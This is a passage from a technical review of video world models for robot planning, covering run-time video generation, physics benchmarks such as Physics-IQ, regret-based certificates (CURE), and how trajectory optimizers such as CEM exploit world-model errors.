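Generating video takes time, and the robot's actions must still be recovered from it. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tests whether generating video is necessary at run time. The model learns to predict video and actions together, but outputs only actions when it controls the robot. In simulation and on real robots, it remained competitive with versions that generated the future first. Removing video prediction from training reduced performance much more. The paper concludes that predicting video may mostly help the network learn useful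 features, and that generating the future at run time may add less.

*iWAM* (2026) reports an important exception. Fast-WAM matched a version that generated the future first on tasks and environments like those in training, but fell well behind it on unseen ones. On familiar tasks, the network may already have learned which action fits each image, while on unfamiliar tasks the generated video can add knowledge from the video model's wider training. The result on unseen tasks matters more for a planner meant to handle arbitrary goals. iWAM tries to keep the benefit of generating the future without the extra computation, by training a model to supply the information about the future that the actions depend on in a single pass.

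Another way to save time is to predict the future in parallel. The robot policy PRIME W0 (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still uses predicted images at run time, but its world model predicts a sub-goal image from the previous observation, so the policy doesn't have to wait for a new prediction before it acts.

The systems described so far usually require retraining a large video model on robot data. In *One from Infinity*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) use V-JEPA 2.1's encoder without retraining it. The encoder turns a short clip of recent frames into features, and they train a network of 60 million parameters to predict both the actions and the features of the coming scene. They argue that the encoder's features already indicate what could happen next, so the small network only has to learn which of these futures the instruction calls for. Like Fast-WAM, the network drops the predicted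 future at run time.

One policy trained this way on LIBERO's 40 tasks succeeded in 98.0% of trials. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and wording of the same tasks, it reached 62.2%, compared with 50.0% for Fast-WAM and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model already trained on other robot data. The policy is a small network that takes about 40 milliseconds per prediction and took 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

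When Du, Xie and colleagues trained the small network to predict only actions, its success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 60.0% to 17.9%. This comparison used a slightly different setup from the main test. The drop supports Fast-WAM's claim that learning to predict the future is useful even if the robot never uses the predictions. Giving the encoder single frames instead of a clip lowered success to 46.4%, which suggests information about motion also matters.

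On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy succeeded in 77%, 83% and 90% of trials on three two-handed tasks, with 30 trials per task. π0.5, a much larger VLA, succeeded in 57%, 50% and 30%. Freezing the encoder saves computation, but the policy still needed about 170 human demonstrations for each task, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needed only new goal photographs.

### Can the system recognize the best future?

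Choosing among several imagined futures can help only if some of the sampled actions are better than others and the score ranks those actions higher. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured these two requirements separately, using Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa.

They paused the simulator at 48 early decisions in four tasks and sampled 16 candidate action sequences at each. For every candidate, they restored the same starting state, executed its first 16 actions and let the same policy finish the task. They could then see which candidates led to success, which a real robot can't know in advance. Choosing at random succeeded in 68.9% of cases. A perfect scoring method, which always chooses a successful candidate when there is one, would have succeeded in 79.2%, a gain of 10.3 percentage points.

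They then used each of several scores to choose among the same candidates, based on the predicted images. They repeated the test at 64 decisions from all stages of the tasks. The robot executed all 32 predicted actions before choosing again.

| Choice among 16 candidates | Early decisions | All stages, full action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Cosmos Policy's own value estimate | 66.7% | 51.6% |
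| Similarity to the current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| A vision-language model's judgement of progress | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Best candidate, known afterwards | 79.2% | 59.4% |

None of the scores beat random choice on the early decisions. In the second test, the value estimate recovered 1.4 of the available 9.2 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The early test provides less evidence about the scores than its 768 simulated runs might suggest. At 42 of the 48 decisions, either every candidate succeeded or every candidate failed, so the choice made no difference. At the other six, only 17.7% of candidates succeeded on average. The value estimate chose a successful candidate at none of the six, but random choice would have found one at only about one of them. The scores missed nearly all the available improvement, but the results don't show that they are worse than chance.

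When Yuan and colleagues picked candidate actions whose movements differed more, the best available success rate stayed the same. The predicted images were also hard to tell apart, differing by an average of only 0.60% per pixel across 194 decisions. Two grasps can look almost identical just before one slips. The results don't show whether the predictions left out the important difference or the scoring method failed to detect it.

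Results were similar when the scores controlled whole episodes. Across 24 tasks, choosing the highest-valued of four candidates succeeded in 66.8% of trials, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate. Yuan and colleagues resampled the tasks and obtained a range from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 3.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

These results are consistent with the 12.5% gain reported for Cosmos Policy, which came after training on the robot's own failures. Yuan and colleagues used the released value estimate without retraining it, and they tested it on different tasks. A planner that imagines several futures may therefore need examples of failure to choose well among them, and each new kind of task may require new examples.

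### How new can the instruction be?

In all these systems except GVP-WM, the user states the goal in words, but the test instructions were often close to the training instructions. UniPi's unseen instructions combined familiar colours and positions in new ways. Its three new tasks differed more from training but still consisted of picking things up and putting them down. Du and colleagues' search over clips handled a rubber doughnut, a rubber cupcake and a wooden hexagon, all absent from its training data, but the robot still moved objects around a table.

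The 98% success rates on LIBERO are almost no evidence that the policies can reach new goals, because the policies were trained on demonstrations of the same tasks. LIBERO-Plus changes the wording and the scene, which tests whether a policy can recognize a familiar task under new conditions.

DreamZero provides the best evidence that a system of this kind can produce movements it was not shown on a robot. Ye and colleagues tested it on verbs and motions absent from its robot data. They cite untying a shoelace as a task that VLAs fail at without training on it. The video generator's training data probably include many people untying shoelaces, even if the robot data contain none. Video pretraining is likely to help less with goals that people rarely film or describe, such as leaving a cup exactly 12 cm from the edge of a table.

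A planner with a separate cost function could take that distance as a number. In DreamZero, the user has to put it in the instruction and rely on the generator to place the cup correctly in the video. UniPi can also steer the video toward an intermediate image while generating it. Du and colleagues used this to make the robot move one particular block, but they showed only examples and no success rate.

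## Checking the physics of predicted futures

A planner uses predicted futures only to compare candidate actions, so an error in a prediction matters if it changes which candidate ranks first. The planner can still choose the right action when a predicted future breaks the laws of physics, and a future that looks flawless can contain an error that leads it to the wrong one.

Suppose a robot can push a cup in two ways. Push A would leave the cup 4 cm from its goal, and push B would leave it 5 cm away. The planner scores each push by the predicted distance between the cup and its goal, where lower is better.

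| | Push A (cm) | Push B (cm) | Push with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distance from the goal | 4 | 5 | A |
| Model with small errors | 4.6 | 4.4 | B |
| Model with large errors | 14 | 15 | A |

The first model is off by only 0.6 cm, but it overestimates one distance and underestimates the other, so the planner picks the worse push. The second model is off by 10 cm for both pushes, but the error cancels in the comparison, so the planner picks the better push.

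### Which errors change the choice

*WorldModelBench* (2025), a test for video generators, checks for five kinds of physical error: objects that move without a force, change shape for no reason, pass through each other, or float, and liquids that flow unnaturally. Wang and colleagues also list objects that appear or disappear without cause and scenes whose geometry drifts during long rollouts.

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) had the video generator Runway Gen 3 continue a scene in which a burning match moves down into a glass of water. As soon as the flame touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it. Another generator, Lumiere, turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green. A planner trying to put out the flame might reject the correct action because of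 the candle. The green table would hardly matter if it appeared in every candidate's future, because it would change all the scores by about the same amount.

| Error | Changes the choice if | Does little harm if |
|---|---|---|
| An object appears, vanishes or merges with another | The robot has to move it or avoid it | It is in the background of every predicted future |
| Objects pass through each other | Some candidates involve a push, a grasp or a collision | No candidate touches anything |
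| An object floats or falls wrongly | Some candidates drop it and others set it down | Every candidate leaves it on the table |
| An object changes colour or shape | The cost depends on that detail, and the change differs between candidates | The same change appears in every future |
| The model ignores the action | The candidates would have different results | The candidates would all have the same result |

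The sink that UniSim added for "wash hands" and the ghost in Genie 2's garden both belong in the first row. Ignored actions are harder to detect. If a model generates the same successful grasp whatever the command, each video may be physically plausible, so a test that checks the physics of one video at a time would miss the error.

### Inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether more data and larger models make such errors go away. They trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The first three frames showed how fast the balls were moving, and the model generated the rest. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and measured the average error in their velocity:

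e = (1 / N|T|) Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢₜ − v̂ᵢₜ|,

where N is the number of balls, |T| is the number of frames measured, v is the velocity in the generated video and v̂ is the true velocity.

The models were nearly perfect within the range of sizes and speeds used in training. For a rolling ball, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, about 0.010 of which came from the measurement itself. Outside that range, the same model's error was 0.427. Neither increasing the number of videos from 30,000 to 3 million nor making the model larger reliably reduced this error.

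The models appeared to copy the most similar training video. Kang and colleagues trained one on videos of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. When they then gave it slower balls, the balls tended to speed up in the generated video. When they added mirrored copies of the training videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. The model turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 test cases.

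The speeding ball shows how such an error could mislead a planner. If all the training pushes were hard, the model may predict that a gentle push also sends the cup too far. The video would look smooth and obey the laws of motion for a harder push, but the planner would reject the gentle push it needs.

The models did better when the training data surrounded the gap. For colliding balls, they did well on combinations of speeds missing from training if the training set contained both lower and higher speeds. They also learned to handle new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used the PHYRE simulator to make videos of a red ball falling among four other objects, chosen from eight types. They trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the 70 possible combinations and tested on 10 others. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, 18% after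 30, and 10% after 60.

The number of training videos also grew tenfold between the smallest and largest sets, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Model size mattered too, since 24% of the videos from a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations were still abnormal. SSIM, a common measure of how closely images match, rose only from 0.943 to 0.951 while most of the abnormal videos disappeared.

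Kang and colleagues' models had at most 456 million parameters, were trained on no physics videos beyond the study's own, and took no actions as input. The results are therefore little evidence of how a large pretrained model behaves when a robot goes beyond the model's training range. However, the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained, which is almost impossible with internet video. The study also found that images can lack the detail needed to predict an outcome, which limits any model that works from them. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a difference of a single pixel, and the models sometimes generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome.

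### Comparing predictions with filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ from real experiments, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They ran each of 66 experiments twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras. The model receives the first three seconds of an eight-second video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description of the scene. It then generates the remaining five seconds.

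Four measures compare the result with the real video. They cover where something moves, where and when it moves, where and how much it moves, and how closely the pixels match. For the first, a program marks every pixel at which motion occurs at any time and computes

IoU = |M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|.

M_real and M_gen are the marked areas in the real and generated videos. If the real motion covers 100 pixels, the generated motion covers 80, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5.

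Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, and their average overlap on this measure was 0.678. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100.

The best of the eight models Motamed and colleagues tested, a version of VideoPoet that received several frames of video, scored 29.5. The best model that started from a single image, Runway Gen 3, scored 22.8, and Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most realistic. The researchers gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and had it pick out the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Lumiere. They found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

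Some of Sora's low score has little to do with physics. Sora often cut to another view although the prompt specified a fixed camera. Such a cut could also cause a planner that compares the last frame with a goal photograph to score a successful plan as a failure.

The score can also be too high. Stable Video Diffusion often generated implausible motion and objects that appeared from nowhere, but it scored about the same as several other models on the location of motion. Conversely, a video can lose points for showing a different outcome that is physically possible.

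### The 2026 revision

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked all 198 test videos. They found that 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained motion that was not part of the physical effect, such as the movement of the apparatus. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant motion from the comparison, and scored every generated video against its own experiment:

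s = ¼ [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_M / r_M)].

The sum covers the three measures of motion. For each measure, v compares the generated video with the first real take, and r compares the second real take with the first. The fraction for the pixel error (MSE) is inverted because a lower error is better. The original test averaged these values over all experiments before dividing, so experiments with very repeatable results had more influence than chaotic ones.

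The table gives the average of four runs for six models that start from a single image, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanV-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan 2.2 lost its lead, partly because some of its original score came from motion unrelated to the experiments. Sora 2 gained the most because clearer instructions reduced unwanted camera movement. The two columns use different formulas, so only the change in ranking is informative.

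Rädsch and colleagues also had one set of Sora 2 videos from October 2025, close to the model's release. Even with the old descriptions, this set scored 40.6 on the revised test, while later runs with those descriptions averaged 15.7. The researchers don't explain the drop, but a robot's planner that depended on a model hosted by another company could get worse in the same way, without anyone changing the robot.

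On the original scoring, the October run reached 42.8, compared with 22.8 for the best single-image model in early 2025. So the generators have improved, but they remain far from 100, the score a second real take would get. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes accurate simulation of physical phenomena as an unresolved challenge. It tests text-to-video models, which are further from robot planning because a planner has to start from the current camera image.

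Physics-IQ has one correct continuation for each starting scene and no alternative actions, so it can measure whether a model correctly predicts how dominoes fall, but not whether it would correctly rank two ways of pushing them. *GEOPHYS* (2026) uses Physics-IQ to evaluate a method of selecting the best of several generated continuations. A planner could use such a method to get a better prediction for each action, but it would still have to compare the actions by how well their predicted outcomes meet the goal.

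### Measuring surprise instead of video

A model that predicts features generates no video to compare with a real one. Researchers can instead test it by violation of expectation, which requires the model to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. IntPhys 2 uses this method. Facebook's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning from video describes the IntPhys 2 scenes as controlled and diverse virtual environments.

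Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In one clip it comes out on the other side, and in a matching clip it has vanished. A feature-predicting model can process both clips, predicting the features of each coming frame and comparing them with the features of the real frame. The total error,

S = Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖,

serves as a measure of surprise. The model gets the pair right if S is higher for the impossible clip, and guessing would be right half the time. Matching the clips closely is important, because otherwise the model could have a higher error for a clip simply because it contains more movement.

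This tests whether the model can recognize an error after it has happened. It doesn't test whether the model can predict how the results of different actions will differ, which is what a planner needs most. A model could have a large prediction error when a ball vanishes and still be unable to predict whether a push will move the ball 5 cm or 10 cm.

### Physical plausibility as a score for actions

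If good actions tended to produce more plausible videos, a planner could use plausibility to choose between actions. Yuan and colleagues tested this by having Cosmos Policy choose among four candidates at a time. They tried the model's own value estimate and 16 other scores, including sharpness, background steadiness, estimated progress, and VideoPhy's rating of physical plausibility.

None of the scores raised the success rate by as much as one percentage point over executing a single candidate without choosing. VideoPhy had the lowest rate, 1.6 points below the single candidate. With 1,200 trials for most scores, chance could explain differences of this size. VideoPhy also received little information, because the released version of Cosmos Policy predicts a single future moment. Yuan and colleagues gave VideoPhy the current image followed by four pictures of that moment, which don't show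 the motion leading up to it.

Even with complete videos, a physical plausibility score will probably help little. It can flag a predicted success that could not really happen, but it can't distinguish a realistic success from a realistic failure, such as a gripper that closes beside a cup and comes up empty.

### Regret: what a wrong prediction costs

A more direct test is to measure how good the planner's decisions are. *World-in-World* tests world models in closed loop, and Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, cite it as evidence that visual quality does not guarantee success at a task. In their own experiments, they measured regret, the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the planner chose:

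regret = μ(x, a\*) − μ(x, â).

x is the scene, a\* is the best action, â is the chosen action, and μ is the average real value of an action in that scene. If the value in the cup example is minus the distance from the goal, choosing push B has a regret of −4 − (−5) = 1 cm, and choosing push A has none. For their results, Kim and colleagues rescaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

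They trace regret to two causes, the model's error in comparing actions and a shortage of recordings of the actions that matter. They call the second low "support". The two causes appear together in an upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ ε ‖α\* − α‖ + [û(a\*) − û(â)], averaged over scenes.

ε is the typical size of the model's error after subtracting the part that is the same for every action. In the cup example, it is 0.6 cm for the model with small errors and zero for the one with large errors, which is why the second model chooses better. û is the value that the model predicts. The last term is zero or negative if the planner always takes the action with the best prediction.

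α measures how much more often the planner takes an action than the people or program that made the recordings. If the planner always takes an action that makes up a quarter of the recordings for that kind of scene, α is 4. If the action makes up only 0.5% of them, α is 200. The α without a star is for the planner, and α\* is for an ideal planner that always takes the best action. If the two planners choose different actions and either action is rare in the recordings, a small ε still allows a lot of regret.

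Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues turned the formula into a check that they call a certificate. For each fixed action b, it computes

Cert_b = predicted gain over b − ε̂ ‖α̂_b − α̂‖,

where the hats mark estimates from the recordings. Suppose the model predicts that the planner's choice is better than b by 0.3, ε̂ is 0.1, and the difference in α is 2. The certificate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the predicted gain is larger than the allowance for error. If b is rare in the recordings and the difference is 8, the certificate is −0.5, and the planner has no good reason to trust the comparison. Kim and colleagues trust a model or a decision when no action's certificate falls below a small negative tolerance.

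Kim and colleagues tested the certificate in a simulation of Language Table, the setup with coloured blocks. The planner used a diffusion model with 28 million parameters and chose one push per video. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead selected the 22% of decisions whose videos were most accurate by PSNR, the selected decisions had a higher average regret (0.49) than the rest (0.26).

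That result partly reflects differences between trained models. Among a single model's decisions, PSNR had almost no relation to regret (a rank correlation of about −0.03), while the certificate's correlation was −0.40. The certificate is therefore useful within a model too, but far from perfect.

### Repairing the model where decisions need it

The certificate is the first part of a method called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore). The other three are remedies. Upweighting trains the model with more emphasis on rarely recorded actions. Running more rollouts averages out randomness in the predictions and lets the planner test more candidates. Exploring means executing actions missing from the recordings, adding the new videos to the training data and retraining.

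To decide what to record, CURE estimates how many examples of each action are missing:

d = max(0, n / (|B|M) − n_b).

n is the number of recordings for similar scenes, |B| the number of possible actions, M the largest α the method accepts, and n_b the number of recordings of action b. With 10,000 recordings, 20 actions and M = 10, each action needs 50 recordings. An action with only 10 is missing 40, and CURE collects new videos in proportion to these shortages.

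Kim and colleagues controlled support by changing the share of videos that departed from one default action. The share was 0.5% at low support, 5% at partial support and 25% at high support. The table gives regret averaged over four settings: a kicked ball in a gust of wind, a simulated arm pushing a block, Language Table in simulation, and Language Table on real video.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
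|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Upweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| New recordings only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Ten models, scored cautiously | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

At low support, new recordings made the biggest difference. In simulated Language Table, adding 300 videos chosen by CURE reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 from the original source, or 300 recorded where the model was most uncertain, reduced it only to 0.38. Spreading the recordings evenly over all actions reduced it to 0.31, almost as much as CURE did, because nearly every action was short of data.

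At low support, testing 128 candidates instead of 16 left the standard model's regret at about 0.75 because its prediction errors were systematic. At partial support, the same increase cut regret from 0.45 to 0.30 for the standard model and from 0.39 to 0.18 for an upweighted model. Faster models such as LeWorldModel therefore help most in parts of the action space that the recordings already cover.

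CURE's videos looked worse than the standard model's. In simulated Language Table, CURE had an FVD of 80, against 22 for the standard model (lower is more realistic). But the standard model's regret was 3.1 times CURE's. In one example, CURE's video shows a blurred, ghostly arm, but the planner still picks the best action available.

Each plan in these experiments consists of one action, so the decisions are simpler than many that robots have to make. On the real video, a separate model had to estimate the results of actions that the original robot had not taken. The main model was also small, but Kim and colleagues repeated the test with CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained generator with two billion parameters, and found a regret of 0.016 for decisions that passed the certificate and 0.245 for the others.

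The certificate is also strict. In simulated Language Table, it passed only 37% of decisions at high support, where every model already had almost no regret. A robot that acted only on certified decisions would often wait or collect data unnecessarily.

A new goal changes the value of each outcome, so the certificate has to be computed again. This needn't require new recordings if a program can score the old ones for the new goal. But the old recordings would still give the planner no support for a goal that depends on an action nobody recorded, such as turning the cup upside down.

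### When predictions do track real outcomes

The low regret at high support is evidence that a world model can rank actions well when its training data cover them. Kang and colleagues' models were likewise accurate within their training range. Comparing whole robot policies is less demanding than ranking individual actions. Google's Gemini Robotics team evaluated policies in a simulator based on the video generator Veo. Kim and colleagues contrast this approach with their own because it relies on evidence from outside the training data, such as real trials.

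Policy evaluation can still work with simulator errors that would make a single decision unreliable. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of real trials and another in 50%, and the simulator predicts the wrong outcome in a random 20% of trials. The simulated success rates are then 62% and 50%, so the better policy still ranks higher over enough trials. Now suppose a planner uses the same simulator to compare a push that works with one that fails, simulating each once and choosing at random if the predicted outcomes are the same. It will pick the failing push 20% of the time.

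## Testing whether the planner exploits the model's errors

A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the world model underestimates its cost. Suppose the model is wrong about only one plan in 1,000, and each time it predicts a perfect result. A check of 100 random plans would probably find no errors. But if the planner scores 9,000 random plans, about nine of them will have this error, and the planner will execute one of those nine unless a real solution scores just as well.

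### Why the winning plan's predicted cost is too low

Write the predicted cost of candidate i as its true cost plus an error, Ĉᵢ = Cᵢ + εᵢ. Suppose all N candidates have the same true cost, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner then picks the candidate with the most negative error. Let M be the size of that underestimate in standard deviations. M is at most x only if no error lies below −xσ, which has probability Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The average of M is therefore

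E[M] = ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve.

| Equally good candidates | Average underestimate of the winner's cost |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 σ |
| 10 | 1.54 σ |
| 100 | 2.51 σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 σ |

The model is right on average about each candidate, but it is too optimistic about the one the planner picks. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The effect shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. For three candidates, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average error of 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they lie two apart.

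If all the candidate plans are equally good, picking the one whose distance from the goal is most underestimated only makes the result worse than predicted. The harm comes when the planner picks a bad plan over a good one. Suppose one plan leaves a cup 2 cm from its goal, all the others leave it 4 cm away, and the errors in the predicted distances have a standard deviation of 1 cm. With nine bad plans, the good plan has the lowest predicted distance about 67% of the time. With 999, this falls to about 12%, because the lowest predicted distance among the bad plans averages 0.8 cm. A wider search helps only if it finds good plans often enough to make up for the larger errors it also finds.

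*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much the planner can lose to these errors. If every candidate's predicted cost is within g of its true cost, the chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost. The planner chose the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so that cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2g above the best plan's. In the earlier example of two pushes, the errors were 0.6 cm, so the limit was 1.2 cm, and the planner lost 1 cm.

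The average prediction error on recorded data sets no such limit, because a planner also scores actions unlike any in the recordings. In experiments by You and colleagues, success rates differed by 14 percentage points between training runs of the same model, and the one-step prediction error did not explain the difference. For the plan that the planner picks, only an underestimate of its cost matters. Overestimating the best plan's cost also matters, because it can make the planner pass over that plan. You and colleagues argue that only underestimates matter, but their formula includes both errors.

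The errors of real candidates are correlated, because the model makes nearly the same prediction, and so much the same mistake, for two nearly identical action sequences. This weakens the effect, since an error shared by all candidates doesn't change their order. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9, the part of the error that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9) σ, or about 0.32 σ. The underestimate for the best of 1,000 candidates then falls from 3.2 σ to about 1.0 σ.

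However, CEM draws each new batch around the plans with the lowest predicted cost in the previous one. If the model underestimated the cost of those plans, the next batch contains many variations on the same mistake, and CEM keeps the most extreme. After 30 rounds, the search can reach errors that random sampling would almost never find. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit similar to the one calculated above, but only for a set of candidates fixed in advance. For CEM, the paper treats the limit as a prediction to test.

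### An early case in a simulated reactor

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues showed that planners can also exploit errors in models that predict measurements instead of images. They trained a network on about 500,000 steps of a simulated chemical reactor, then used it to plan how to raise the reactor's output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves. They started from a conventional controller's plan and refined it with 10,000 gradient steps. The final plan switched the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the result was far from the network's prediction and the pressure exceeded its limit.

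They also plotted predicted and true reward during the search for Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controls. The predicted reward stayed high while the true reward fell. The gap was widest with gradient descent, but it also appeared with CEM. Cartpole, which has one control, showed no such gap. The plots show single moments with models trained on only five episodes, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

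### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit the errors of released world models that predict features. They compare the problem to an adversarial example, such as an image adjusted until a classifier labels it a cat although it looks nothing like one. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, they call the plan adversarial if it fails when executed and genuine if it succeeds.

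The main experiments used DINO-WM on Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, and LeWorldModel on Cube and TwoRoom. Wall had 148 problems, and Cube and TwoRoom had 200 each. CEM sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and kept the best 30. The plan, a sequence of 25 actions, was the mean of the distribution fitted to them.

Normally the planner returns only the final mean. Tian and colleagues executed the mean after every iteration, always from the same starting state. They recorded whether each mean reached the goal and compared its predicted cost with its true cost, which is computed from the simulator's image instead of the model's prediction.

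On Wall, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the search continued to 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. The decline was small on the other two tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. Over the whole search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks.

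Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall to see what CEM was selecting for. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates averaged 85% of the predicted difference. At iteration 20, it averaged only 44%, so more than half of a candidate's predicted advantage was model error. Tripling the number of candidates per iteration gave a final success rate of 45% on Wall and 59% on Cube, and they do not consider either a significant gain.

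### The adversarial rate of thirteen planners

The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the final plan fails to solve, counting only problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved. On Wall, CEM had a working plan in at least one iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

Tian and colleagues calculated the rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, including MPPI. They added JEPA-WM, a model that Terver and colleagues released with their study of design choices.

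| World model | Task | Search | Problems solved at some iteration | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
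| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

They conclude that the seven planners with rates of 14% or more need repair and that the other six are sound. The boundary between the two groups is less clear than that, because 95% confidence intervals for planners on opposite sides of it can overlap. The interval is about 9% to 22% for JEPA-WM on Wall with CEM (15 failures in 104 problems), which is in the first group, and about 5% to 13% for LeWorldModel on Push-T (15 in 178), which is in the second.

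The rate can also count successes that were partly luck. The planner solved 122 Wall problems at some iteration, but only 83 at iteration 11, the best single iteration. In some cases the agent may have ended just inside the target area once and just outside it later. But luck alone would not explain why the later, failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier, successful one on all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems where the researchers could compare the two.

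### Why the model's own scores miss the failures

One safeguard is to reject any plan that the model scores as doubtful. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some point and tested whether each of several scores separated later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

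| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unfamiliar data | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The predicted cost doesn't reveal when a plan exploits the model's errors, because CEM has already used that cost to select the plan. Suppose a working plan has a true and predicted cost of 1. CEM will choose a plan with a true cost of 10 over it only if the model underestimates that cost by more than 9, which makes the bad plan's predicted cost lower than the working plan's.

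Distance to the training data fails for a similar reason. The planner searches for a predicted future that matches the goal, which is an ordinary image. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be. A person looking at the predicted image would see an agent or a cube in the right place.

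Scores based on the planned actions did a little better on Wall, where some actions were larger than any in the training data. Their AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.63 there, but at most 0.56 on Cube. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside the training range, and when all actions were limited to that range, the adversarial rate on Cube was still 16%. The model mispredicted the result of combining actions that were individually within the range.

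### The wrong labels behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures of DINO-WM on Wall to a mistake in its released training data. Each recording contains images and the agent's stored position, and DINO-WM learns to predict both. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions.

The model learned both rates, so it predicts that an action moves the agent half as far as it really does. According to the position labels, moving the agent 10 units takes 10 units of action, but those actions would move it 20 units. The longer search found plans that exploited this error by using actions that were too large.

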